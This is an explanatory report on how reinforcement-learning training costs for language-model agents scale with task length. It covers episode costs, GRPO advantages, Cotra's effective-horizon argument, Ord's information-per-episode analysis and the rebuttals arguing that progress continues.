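# The cost of training AI agents by reinforcement learning as tasks get longer

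## How reinforcement learning trains agents, and what an episode costs

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system attempts a task and receives a score, and is then adjusted to make the choices that led to good scores more likely. AI developers use this method to turn large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, into agents. An agent is a language model that can use tools such as a command line or a web browser. It works through a task in many rounds of writing, acting and reading the results.

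*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes how developers applied reinforcement learning to language models in stages. They first used it to fit short answers to human preferences, then to improve long chains of reasoning in mathematics and code, and from 2024 to train agents over many rounds of tool use. Attempts grew from around 500 tokens in the first stage to 100,000 or more in the last. Longer attempts make training more expensive because the model has to generate its own training data, and the developer pays for every attempt, including the failures. Pretraining, the earlier phase in which a model learns to predict text, instead uses data that people have already written.

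### The training loop

An episode is one complete attempt at a task during training, from the instruction to the final reward. "Rollout" means generating episodes, and a "trajectory" is the record of one. The current model generates a batch of episodes, and a grader scores them. An update then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actions in the better-scoring episodes more probable. The updated model generates the next batch.

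*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical setup for coding agents, although it was used for testing them, not training them. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects. The agent starts with a snapshot of the project and a description of the problem. In each turn it takes one action, such as opening a file or running a test, and receives the result. It may take up to 250 turns and two hours. The grader runs the project's tests on the finished code and counts a success only if all of them pass. The files, tools and grader together make up the environment.

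A developer who trained on such tasks could give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else. This is called an outcome reward. It comes only at the end of the episode and doesn't show which turns helped. Working out which actions caused the result is called credit assignment.

Much of the loop's computation goes to generating attempts. Patel and AJ (2025) report in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that the model makes anywhere from a few to several hundred attempts per question. They also note that most environments run on separate servers with ordinary processors, while the model runs on graphics processors (GPUs). An agent episode therefore occupies two kinds of hardware, and each can be left waiting for the other.

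### Four meanings of "horizon"

Writers on long tasks use "horizon" for at least four quantities: the number of turns, the number of tokens, the hours an agent works, and the hours a skilled person would need. The same task can be long by one of these measures and short by another.

Take an ordinary bug fix. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would need for each issue. By Zhou and colleagues' count, 38.8% of the tasks fall under 15 minutes, 52.2% between 15 minutes and an hour, and 9% above an hour. Suppose this bug would take the engineer 45 minutes. *FC-SWE* (2026), which trained a small model on software engineering tasks, recorded an average of 60.4 turns and 17,800 generated tokens per attempt in its baseline runs, with a 30-minute limit on the agent. The horizon of the bug fix is then 45 minutes in skilled-human time, at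 most 30 minutes in agent time, about 60 turns, or about 18,000 tokens. (The pairing is only an illustration, since the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty.)

Token counts depend on which tokens are included. The 17,800 are tokens that the model wrote. Zhang cites another software setup with nearly the same number of turns, about 64, but about 131,000 tokens, which probably include the files and test results the agent read. Counting everything sent to the model gives a still larger total, because the program that runs the agent usually resends the accumulated history at every turn and the same early tokens are counted repeatedly.

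*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts tokens in this third way. Its benchmark consists of 20 large projects, such as writing a C compiler from scratch, and the median attempt used 7.6 million tokens. The models generated only about 0.5% of all the tokens in the study, or a mean of roughly 150,000 per attempt. The total depends heavily on the program surrounding the model. GPT-5.5's median was 0.4 million tokens under one such program and 4.8 million under another.

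The same projects would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, and the agents had time limits of 2 to 10 hours. Compared with the bug fix, the projects require more than fifty times as much skilled-human time, but the agents generated only about eight times as many tokens. A forecast in human hours therefore does not convert directly into a training cost. The comparison does not establish a rate of growth, because every agent solved fewer than 30% of the tasks and many attempts stopped well short of a finished project.

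The best-known forecasts nonetheless measure task length in human hours. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest update. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against reading the time horizon as how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR also counts only coherent pieces of work, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task.

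### From a reward to an update

Theorists call the model in training a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. Training aims to raise the policy's expected reward, the average over all the episodes it might generate. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the weights so that this average rises fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

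Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J(\theta)$ for the expected reward, and $T$ for the number of actions in an episode. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over episodes that the current policy generates. The action $a_t$ is usually a single token, and $s_t$ is everything before it: the instruction, the agent's own earlier output and the results of its tool calls. The policy gives that action the probability $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction of change in the weights that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better the action turned out than expected. A positive advantage makes the action more likely in future, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero contributes nothing to the update.

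*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the sum from the probability of a whole episode. That probability is a long product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on the weights, so they drop out of the gradient. A developer can therefore train an agent on a compiler or a website without a mathematical model of how it works, but still has to run the compiler or website, because the average has to come from sampled episodes.

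Using the plain reward instead of the advantage would not change the formula's average direction. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so pushing them all up equally has no effect, and subtracting an expected reward therefore leaves the average unchanged. The subtraction does reduce the noise in an estimate from a limited number of episodes. This saves money when episodes are expensive, because a noisier estimate needs more of them.

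The expectation can come from a value model, also called a critic, which is a second network that learns to predict the final reward from a point partway through an episode. If its prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.6 after the agent finds the faulty line, that turn has an advantage of about 0.4, while turns that don't change the prediction have an advantage of about zero. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for language models, uses a value model. Shen and colleagues note that the value model has to be about as large as the policy, which roughly doubles memory and computation, and that its predictions become unreliable when the only reward is a pass or a fail at the end.

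### GRPO and a worked example

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the average score of the group serves as the expectation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents. This may be truer of published research than of the largest companies: Patel and AJ expected those to stay with their own variants of PPO, since they are less short of computing power. For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$, the advantage is

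$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at one bug fix, and two succeed. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73. Each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The two pushes up and the six pushes down cancel exactly, as they always do in this scheme. (The calculation divides by eight, the number of attempts, as do the definitions in Shen and colleagues and in *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026). Software that divides by seven gives slightly smaller advantages.)

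With pass-or-fail rewards, the advantages depend only on the fraction of attempts that succeed, and *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) gives the formula. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure's is −0.38. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that advantages grow when nearly all the attempts succeed or nearly all fail. But if all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the developer has paid for eight episodes and learned nothing from comparing them. This is a serious problem for tasks at the edge of what a model can do.

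GRPO with an outcome reward also gives every token in an episode the same credit. In a successful attempt of 17,800 tokens, each token receives +1.73, whether it belongs to the command that exposed the bug or to twenty turns of looking in the wrong folder. In Zhang's example of a failed episode, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of sound actions after it. The original formula also averages over the tokens of each episode, so each token counts for less in a longer episode. Over many episodes, useful actions should appear more often in successes than in failures, and the effects of useless ones should roughly cancel out. How many episodes that takes is one of the main points in dispute.

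### Two sums: computation and elapsed time

The bill for a training run is, to a first approximation,

$$\text{training compute} \approx N \times L \times c \;+\; \text{environments and grading}$$

where $N$ is the number of episodes, $L$ the number of tokens per episode and $c$ the computation per token. The last of these covers both generating a token and learning from it, and is not quite a constant, since a token late in a long history takes more work than an early one. Environments and grading come on top because they often run on other machines and follow their own logic: a test suite that takes ten minutes takes ten minutes however few tokens the agent writes.

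Suppose each update uses 64 tasks with eight attempts at each, or 512 episodes. If each episode generates 17,800 tokens, as in the bug fix, one update requires about 9 million generated tokens. At 150,000 tokens per episode, as in the SWE-Marathon projects, it requires about 77 million. In mid-2025, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* that training used 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, and that the tasks people hoped to train on next would use 1 million to 100 million. With everything else fixed, that increase would multiply the first term by 10 to 10,000.

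Elapsed time follows a different sum:

$$\text{elapsed time} \approx U \times w$$

where $U$ is the number of successive updates and $w$ the wait for each. Episodes within a batch can run side by side, so more hardware allows more episodes without a longer wait. It does much less for the length of a single episode, whose turns have to happen in order. In the simplest scheme the update waits for the slowest episode in the batch. A thousand updates with a 30-minute wait take about three weeks. With a 10-hour wait they take nearly 14 months, whatever the budget. Developers can shorten this by updating on episodes as they arrive, at the price of learning from data that a slightly older version of the model produced.

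Some factors affect both the clock time and the hardware bill. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) gives the clock time per training task as proportional to the number of attempts, times the maximum number of turns, times the time taken to execute each turn. If the attempts run in parallel, their number no longer affects the clock time, but it still affects the hardware bill. Slow tools can also add to the bill. Zhou and colleagues compute cost as running time multiplied by the number of GPUs, so the time an agent spends waiting for a test result is charged too. Their method overstates the expense, because it charges each task as if it had the GPUs to itself when up to 30 tasks were sharing them.

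Suppose tasks double in length, measured in turns. If the agent writes as much per turn as before, $L$ doubles, and if each turn takes as long as before, so does the wait. The computation per token also rises, by an amount that depends on the model's design and how much history it keeps. Doubling the task length doesn't by itself determine how $N$ and $U$ change. If a model needs no more episodes to learn a long task than a short one, the computation needed to process all the tokens grows little faster than the task. If it needs twice as many episodes, that computation at least quadruples, and the elapsed time quadruples too unless the extra episodes fit into larger batches. The dispute over long-task training is about which of these quantities grow as tasks lengthen, and how fast.

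## The argument that longer episodes will slow progress

The worry that long tasks will take a lot of computation to learn is older than today's agents. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, roughly a model that could make the economy grow ten times as fast. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, named the effective horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty.

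### Cotra's effective horizon length

Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* defines the effective horizon length as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to an AI system makes it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, one token is enough. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* compares balancing a pole on one's hand, where feedback takes less than a second, with running a company, where it takes months or years. The horizon for running a company could be up to 100 million times as long.

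Cotra put this quantity into a formula for training compute:

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

$F$ is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the amount of thinking a person does in one second, regardless of hardware speed. $H$ is the effective horizon in subjective seconds. $P$ is the number of weights in the model, and $K$ and $\alpha$ are constants that Cotra estimated from earlier research on how data needs grow with model size. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of horizons' worth of experience needed to train the model. Because $H$ multiplies the other terms, a task with a horizon ten times as long takes ten times as much computation to learn.

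One of Cotra's examples is a small model, with about 3 billion weights, that learns to pick up any new video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed that it takes one hour of play to see whether the model has become a better learner. Under her formula, training would take about 65 billion hours of play and 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic), which she priced at $200 million. If one minute of play were enough, training the same model would cost about $3 million.

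For transformative AI she considered horizons from one second to 32 years and split them into three bands.

| Band | Effective horizon (subjective time) | Median horizon | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ FLOP |

(Cotra's text starts the long band at 8.8 hours, which looks like a mistake because she also says the bands are equally wide on a logarithmic scale.) Training GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. The short band therefore required 100 million times as much compute as GPT-3, and the long band required ten million times as much as the short band, with nearly all of that further increase due to the horizon.

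Her argument for long horizons was that a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability that natural selection shaped over generations lasting months or years. But she listed reasons why the effective horizon might be much shorter than the task. For example, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota played well with a horizon of about 2 minutes, although a game lasts about 20, largely because its fast tactical play made up for mediocre strategy.

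Most tasks combine quick skills with slow ones. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction $q$ of the training data goes to skills that take a second, the same fraction of the remainder to skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon of the mixture is 15 minutes if $q$ is 0.8 and 4.4 years if $q$ is 0.2. The cost of long tasks therefore depends almost entirely on how much of the learning has to take place at full length, which nobody had measured in 2020. The data requirement also may not grow in proportion to the horizon. In an exchange with cfoster0 on the Alignment Forum, Jacob Hilton described a toy experiment in which only part of the requirement grew with the horizon.

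Cotra's forecast of transformative AI around the 2050s now looks too late, but this is only weak evidence against the horizon multiplier. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. The essay also argues that seconds were too short a horizon, because models have already moved past tasks of that length, and that years are probably too long, because most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do. However, a model that can complete an hour-long task may not have needed hour-long feedback to learn it.

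### Ord's calculation: bits per episode

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford restated the argument as it applies to language models in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He measured, in bits, how much information a model receives. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, the model predicts the next token and is then given the correct one. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 after accounting for some tokens being much more common than others. Late in pretraining, the model can predict most of the text from what came before, and Ord estimated that each token then provides about 3 bits of new information. As a rough check, he assumed that GPT-4 had about 10¹² weights, able to hold some 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained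 on about 10¹³ tokens. Dividing the bits by the tokens also gives 3 bits per token.

An outcome reward of pass or fail conveys far less. If the model passes a fraction $p$ of its attempts, the average information in one result is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Here $H$ stands for information, not Cotra's horizon. It is highest, at 1 bit, when the model passes half the time. It falls to 0.81 bits at two successes in eight, as in the earlier bug-fix example, and to 0.08 bits at one success in a hundred.

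Ord then divided the information gained from each episode by the episode's length in tokens. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and its May 2025 update used about 23,000. With 10,000 tokens as a round minimum, the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, or about one 30,000th of the pretraining figure. For agents, Ord started from METR's tests of OpenAI's o3, which succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. METR allowed it 16 million tokens per task, input and output combined, and Ord guessed that 1 million of them were output. One bit per million tokens is about one three-millionth of the pretraining figure, a ratio Ord described as on the order of a millionth.

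The assumption of a million tokens per episode is the weakest part of the calculation. The ratio would be roughly 50,000 instead of 3 million with the 17,800 tokens of the earlier bug-fix example, and roughly 450,000 with the 150,000 tokens of the SWE-Marathon projects. Those ratios are still very large, and the ratio grows in direct proportion to the length of the episode.

Ord borrowed an illustration from Steve Newman's *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (Second Thoughts, August 2025), which considers how developers would train models to run month-long projects. Newman wrote that "one bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress". Taken literally, this describes a single agent working at human speed. A developer who ran 10,000 month-long episodes in parallel would get up to 10,000 bits a month, but would also pay for 10,000 months of agent work.

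An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast adds that each episode may also provide fewer bits of information. In pretraining, a model that gives the right token a probability of 1 in 100,000 learns nearly 17 bits when it sees the answer. A model that has to find the same token by trial and error, and is told only whether each guess is right, learns about 0.0002 bits per guess on average. Long tasks are likely to start with low success rates. Training on them may therefore cost more both because each result takes more tokens and because it provides less information, unless developers choose tasks that the model can already do fairly often.

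### How much the bits matter

Ord cautioned that his numbers are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn less in either kind of training. A score for partial success could carry more than one bit, although he doubted that a model could use more than a few. The bits also differ in value, because whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while much of pretraining goes into details such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay makes a similar concession and adds that online text seldom records how someone noticed and corrected a mistake.

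A model's ability does not depend simply on how many bits of information it receives in training. A run of a million pass-or-fail episodes supplies at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, from its rewards, and Ord estimates that GPT-4's weights can hold about 30 million times as much. Yet reinforcement learning has made language models strong at mathematics and programming. A small amount of information can evidently have a large effect when it selects among abilities the model already acquired in pretraining.

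Ord's own explanation was that reinforcement learning gives a model depth in the areas a developer trains it on, but less breadth. DeepMind's game-playing systems became far better than any person at Go or at particular Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, improved models at thousands of things nobody had aimed for. He expected fewer of these unplanned improvements as developers shifted their spending to reinforcement learning.

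### Ten thousand times the training for a hundred times the thinking

The bit count does not show how fast performance improves as spending rises. To examine this, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses charts that OpenAI published with its reasoning models. The charts plot scores on a mathematics competition against computation on a logarithmic scale, where each step to the right multiplies the computation by ten.

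When OpenAI let its first reasoning model, o1, use 100 times as much computation to answer, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. That is about half the gain, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much training computation. A later chart of o1 and its successor, o3, shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training computation, close to what this rate would give.

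Ord also compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Two earlier studies suggested that a model needs about 1,000 times as much computation at answering time to match one of these improvements. Ord doubled the number of tenfold increases from three to six, which means that reinforcement learning would need 1,000,000 times as much compute to produce the same improvement.

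Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost of training because they started from almost nothing. If a tenfold increase takes reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of the pretraining bill, the total rises by less than 10%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Judging by its launch chart for Grok 4, xAI seemed to have reached equal spending in July 2025, and Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. He expected perhaps another 10-fold or 100-fold increase before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

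These slopes come mainly from one company's promotional charts and one competition. Scores cannot exceed 100%, and Ord acknowledged that his straight lines were presumably the middle of an S-shaped curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which draws on more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, fits S-shaped curves and treats a training method's maximum performance separately from how efficiently the method reaches it. A slope measured on part of one company's curve is weak evidence about another method or a harder test.

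Training and thinking time can also substitute for each other only up to a point. Ord found that reinforcement learning let a model make productive use of about 30 times as many tokens. An untrained model might waste the extra tokens, so expressing the value of training as an equivalent amount of thinking time leaves out some of its benefit.

### Why a constant inefficiency is not enough

Ord wrote that the poor scaling "fits with" the low information per token. Critics pointed out a gap in this step. Suppose that performance $S$ rises with the logarithm of useful compute:

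$$S = a + b\log_{10} C$$

If reinforcement learning extracts only a 10,000th as much from each unit of compute, $C$ becomes $C/10{,}000$ and the equation becomes

$$S = a - 4b + b\log_{10} C$$

A constant inefficiency, however large, moves the whole line down by a fixed amount but leaves its slope at $b$, so a tenfold increase in compute still produces the same improvement. The line flattens only if the inefficiency grows during training.

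Ord accepted the point and replied that it does grow, because episodes get longer. He read a chart in DeepSeek's R1 paper as showing the average response lengthening in nearly a straight line, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 episodes. (If the 8,000 are updates that each use the same number of episodes, the reasoning is unchanged.)

Suppose, then, that the $n$th episode has a length of $kn$ tokens, where $k$ is a constant, and that computation per token stays the same. The total over $N$ episodes is

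$$C \propto \sum_{n=1}^{N} kn = \frac{kN(N+1)}{2} \approx \frac{k}{2}N^2$$

Compute grows as the square of the number of episodes, so the number of episodes grows only as the square root of compute. A hundred times the compute buys ten times the episodes, and 10,000 times the compute buys 100 times. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of episodes, then

$$S = a' + b\log_{10} N = a'' + \frac{b}{2}\log_{10} C$$

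where $a'$ and $a''$ are constants. The slope is half what it would be with episodes of fixed length. More generally, if length grows as $n^m$, the slope is divided by $m+1$.

The effect is smaller with DeepSeek's numbers because responses did not start at zero length. The first 800 episodes would average about 925 tokens and the full 8,000 about 4,750, so ten times the episodes would use about 51 times the tokens, rather than 100 times. The ratio approaches 100 as the starting length becomes negligible.

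This could account for the whole difference between 10,000-fold and 100-fold in Ord's comparison, but only if performance rises as steeply with the number of training episodes as it does with thinking time. The derivation does not show that it does. OpenAI also has not published the episode lengths behind its charts, so the square root is only a possible explanation.

Longer episodes explain less of the difference between reinforcement learning and pretraining. By Ord's estimate, reinforcement learning needs six tenfold increases in compute where pretraining needs two, a threefold difference in slope. Longer episodes account for a factor of two. The remaining factor of 1.5 is the estimated exchange rate between pretraining and thinking time, and one of Ord's two sources for it is a study of board games. One critic guessed that the true difference in slope was between 1.5 and 2, and smaller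 where developers hold episode length fixed.

Whether length keeps growing depends partly on the developer. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a small model's responses grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 rounds of training, while its accuracy more than tripled. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two projects in which responses levelled off at about 9,000 and 5,000 tokens, well below their respective caps of 24,000 and 16,000. Once length levels off, compute again grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and growing length no longer reduces the slope.

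Some of the growth is also waste. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, found that responses kept getting longer even on easy questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt. Doubling the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response but raised the reward only marginally. Developers can trim that kind of growth, but growth is much harder to avoid when the tasks themselves get longer, as they must if agents are to learn week-long projects by attempting them from start to finish. The square-root argument is strongest in that case.

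### What the argument predicts

While reinforcement learning used only a small share of total training compute, developers could increase it far faster than they bought computers. Once it catches up with pretraining, it can grow little faster than the total. Astral Codex Ten puts that growth at about 3.6 times a year, which doubles compute every six and a half months. If longer tasks take no more episodes to learn than short ones, episode length can double at that rate at best. If the number of episodes has to rise in proportion to their length, each doubling of length requires four times the compute and takes 13 months. Algorithmic progress of 3 times a year, the same essay's estimate, would shorten these times to about 3.5 and 7 months if it applied fully to training on long episodes.

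These limits apply to tokens per episode, and task length measured in skilled-human hours can grow faster than tokens. Still, if full-length episodes are necessary, METR's time horizon should start taking longer to double within a year or two of late 2025, when Ord judged that the cheap increases were nearly over. If it kept doubling as fast as before, that would mean developers had made long episodes cheaper, needed fewer of them, or found a way to teach long tasks without them.

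Ord's account of breadth implies a different pattern, with large gains on the kinds of task that developers train on and much smaller gains elsewhere. The square-root explanation is the easiest of these claims to test directly. If it is correct, performance should rise about twice as steeply with the logarithm of compute in a training run with episodes of fixed length as in an otherwise identical run whose episodes lengthen steadily.

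## The argument that progress will continue despite longer episodes

By the spring of 2026, AI progress still looked fast, although many people had expected longer tasks to slow it. In *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel invited short essays on what this expectation had missed. He gave two reasons for the expected slowdown. As tasks get longer, an AI has to do days of work before anyone can tell whether it did the job right, so each unit of compute yields less reward signal. Developers had also increased their reinforcement learning compute many times over between GPT-4 and o3, and could not immediately do so again.

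The contest drew more than 600 essays, but all three winners wrote about its other questions, according to Patel's *Blog prize winners*. The main replies to this question appeared elsewhere, some of them before the contest.

Patel's second reason has held up only in part. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the growth in compute spending at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. At these rates a tenfold increase takes about 20 months for Anthropic and 25 for OpenAI. That is too slow to repeat the early jumps in reinforcement learning, but budgets are still growing quickly. (The totals cover all computing, not just training.)

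### Better training methods and cheaper attempts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking. Epoch agreed that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, but disputed the number. OpenAI had removed the figures from the compute axis of its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes off a handful of points.

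Epoch also argued that the slope depends on the training method. In one comparison from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the paper's own recipe as with GRPO. If a slope twice as steep applied to OpenAI's models, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold and Ord's gap would disappear. Epoch cautioned that these experiments were far smaller than o1 or o3. It thought methods had probably improved a great deal since those models, because OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a small part of training costs. That is plausible, but Epoch had no measurements of the improvement.

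It also matters what kind of improvement a new method brings. The S-shaped curve that the scaling study fits is

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R$ is the pass rate after training compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting rate, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Lowering $C_{\text{mid}}$ only shifts the curve along the compute axis, as removing a constant inefficiency would. A method has to raise $B$ or $A$ to get the same improvement from a smaller multiple of compute.

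Short experiments can't settle which curve applies at large scale. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both this S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to the same training runs, and both matched the data almost perfectly. Their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. A 10,000-fold increase in compute is more than 13 doublings, so the finding counts against confident extrapolation by either side.

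Epoch also argued that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch roughly estimated that prices generally fell 5 to 10 times a year. A later estimate from Epoch AI (2026), by David Roodman and Lynette Bye, is 13 times a year.

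These are prices for using a model, but they are relevant to training because generating episodes is the same kind of work as answering users. Not every saving carries over, though. Part of the price decline comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one, and a developer training the strongest model usually has to generate episodes with that model. Epoch added that distilled models tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, and that models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents.

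In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) also found that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. After allowing for competition between sellers and cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms. But the price of running the best models on those benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. They suggested that reinforcement learning costs may follow the same pattern.

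Whether efficiency keeps up with task length depends heavily on which of these numbers applies. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post from early 2026, puts the growth of METR's time horizon at tenfold a year. Suppose that a task ten times as long takes ten times as much agent work to attempt. If the price of that work falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, the cost of an attempt at the longest tasks at most doubles each year, and spending is growing faster than that. With only the threefold gain from algorithms, the computation per attempt grows about 3.3-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten reports that training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, so almost none of that growth would be left for extra attempts. Assuming that agent work grows in proportion to task length may be too pessimistic, since the SWE-Marathon agents generated far fewer extra tokens than the extra human hours would suggest.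 However, neither calculation accounts for long tasks needing more episodes.

Estimates for training itself are higher still. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post from December 2025, argues that the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability may fall up to 60-fold a year. Some of its data give 16- to 26-fold, and one commenter found those figures reasonable as a fall in cost but thought they overstated algorithmic progress. Catching up is also easier than going first, because a follower can copy methods and train on a stronger model's outputs. The first developer to train an agent on month-long projects will have no stronger model to learn from.

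### Persistence, bug fixes and better pretraining

Much of the improvement in agents may have needed little extra reinforcement learning. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, a reply to Patel's question, Sean Goedecke first pointed to programming mistakes as an explanation. He repeated one account that an early GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers in a 16-bit format, which loses accuracy once the total is large. Fixing errors like this could make the same hardware much more productive. However, each fix is a one-off gain, and Goedecke doubted that even people inside the AI companies know how much computation bugs waste.

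Goedecke also suggests that long tasks depend on traits other than intelligence, such as persistence, familiarity with common tools and attention to a long history. His example is *The Illusion of Thinking*, an Apple paper that tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the number of moves grows rapidly with the number of disks. The models failed the larger puzzles. Goedecke concluded from their outputs that they had not attempted the full solution because it would take hundreds of moves. The same models could write a program to solve the puzzle, or work correctly through any smaller part of it.

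If models lacked persistence rather than skill, developers might supply it with a modest amount of training or even a change to the instructions. A model that gives up at step 50 can appear to have a short horizon although it has every skill the task requires. The example is good evidence that this can happen, but it doesn't show that teaching persistence takes little training. A footnote in Goedecke's essay suggests otherwise. His "pet theory" is that models became better agents in 2025 because developers trained them on longer and longer records of agent work. The two ideas are compatible if a few long episodes are enough to teach a general habit of carrying on, but Goedecke offered no evidence on how many it takes.

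He also questioned whether progress had continued at the same pace, since people find it hard to rank systems that are about as capable as they are. This is a fair concern about people's impressions, but it applies less to METR's time horizon, which depends on whether the model completed the task.

12 Grams of Carbon's *Why is AI still scaling?* argues that reinforcement learning did not drive most of the progress. It credits larger and better pretraining, along with product design, and notes that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both came from newly pretrained models. According to the essay, reinforcement learning helps a model reach a ceiling set by pretraining. The essay gives no figures for how much each contributed, and the effects are hard to separate because a new pretrained model usually arrives with new reinforcement learning. Even if the essay is right, long episodes may be as inefficient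 as Ord calculated, with progress continuing because of pretraining.

Patel had not settled the matter either. In a companion list, *More open questions*, he asked whether AI companies had made coding agents work over long tasks by adding more training environments or by finding something more specific. He also asked whether models now learn more from each example or developers give them better examples. Better examples would help with the slope as well as the starting point. While reinforcement learning was cheap, developers could increase computation more easily than they could build good new tasks, but a model that practises too long on a narrow set of tasks gains less and less from it. As computation becomes the larger expense, spending on tasks makes more sense.

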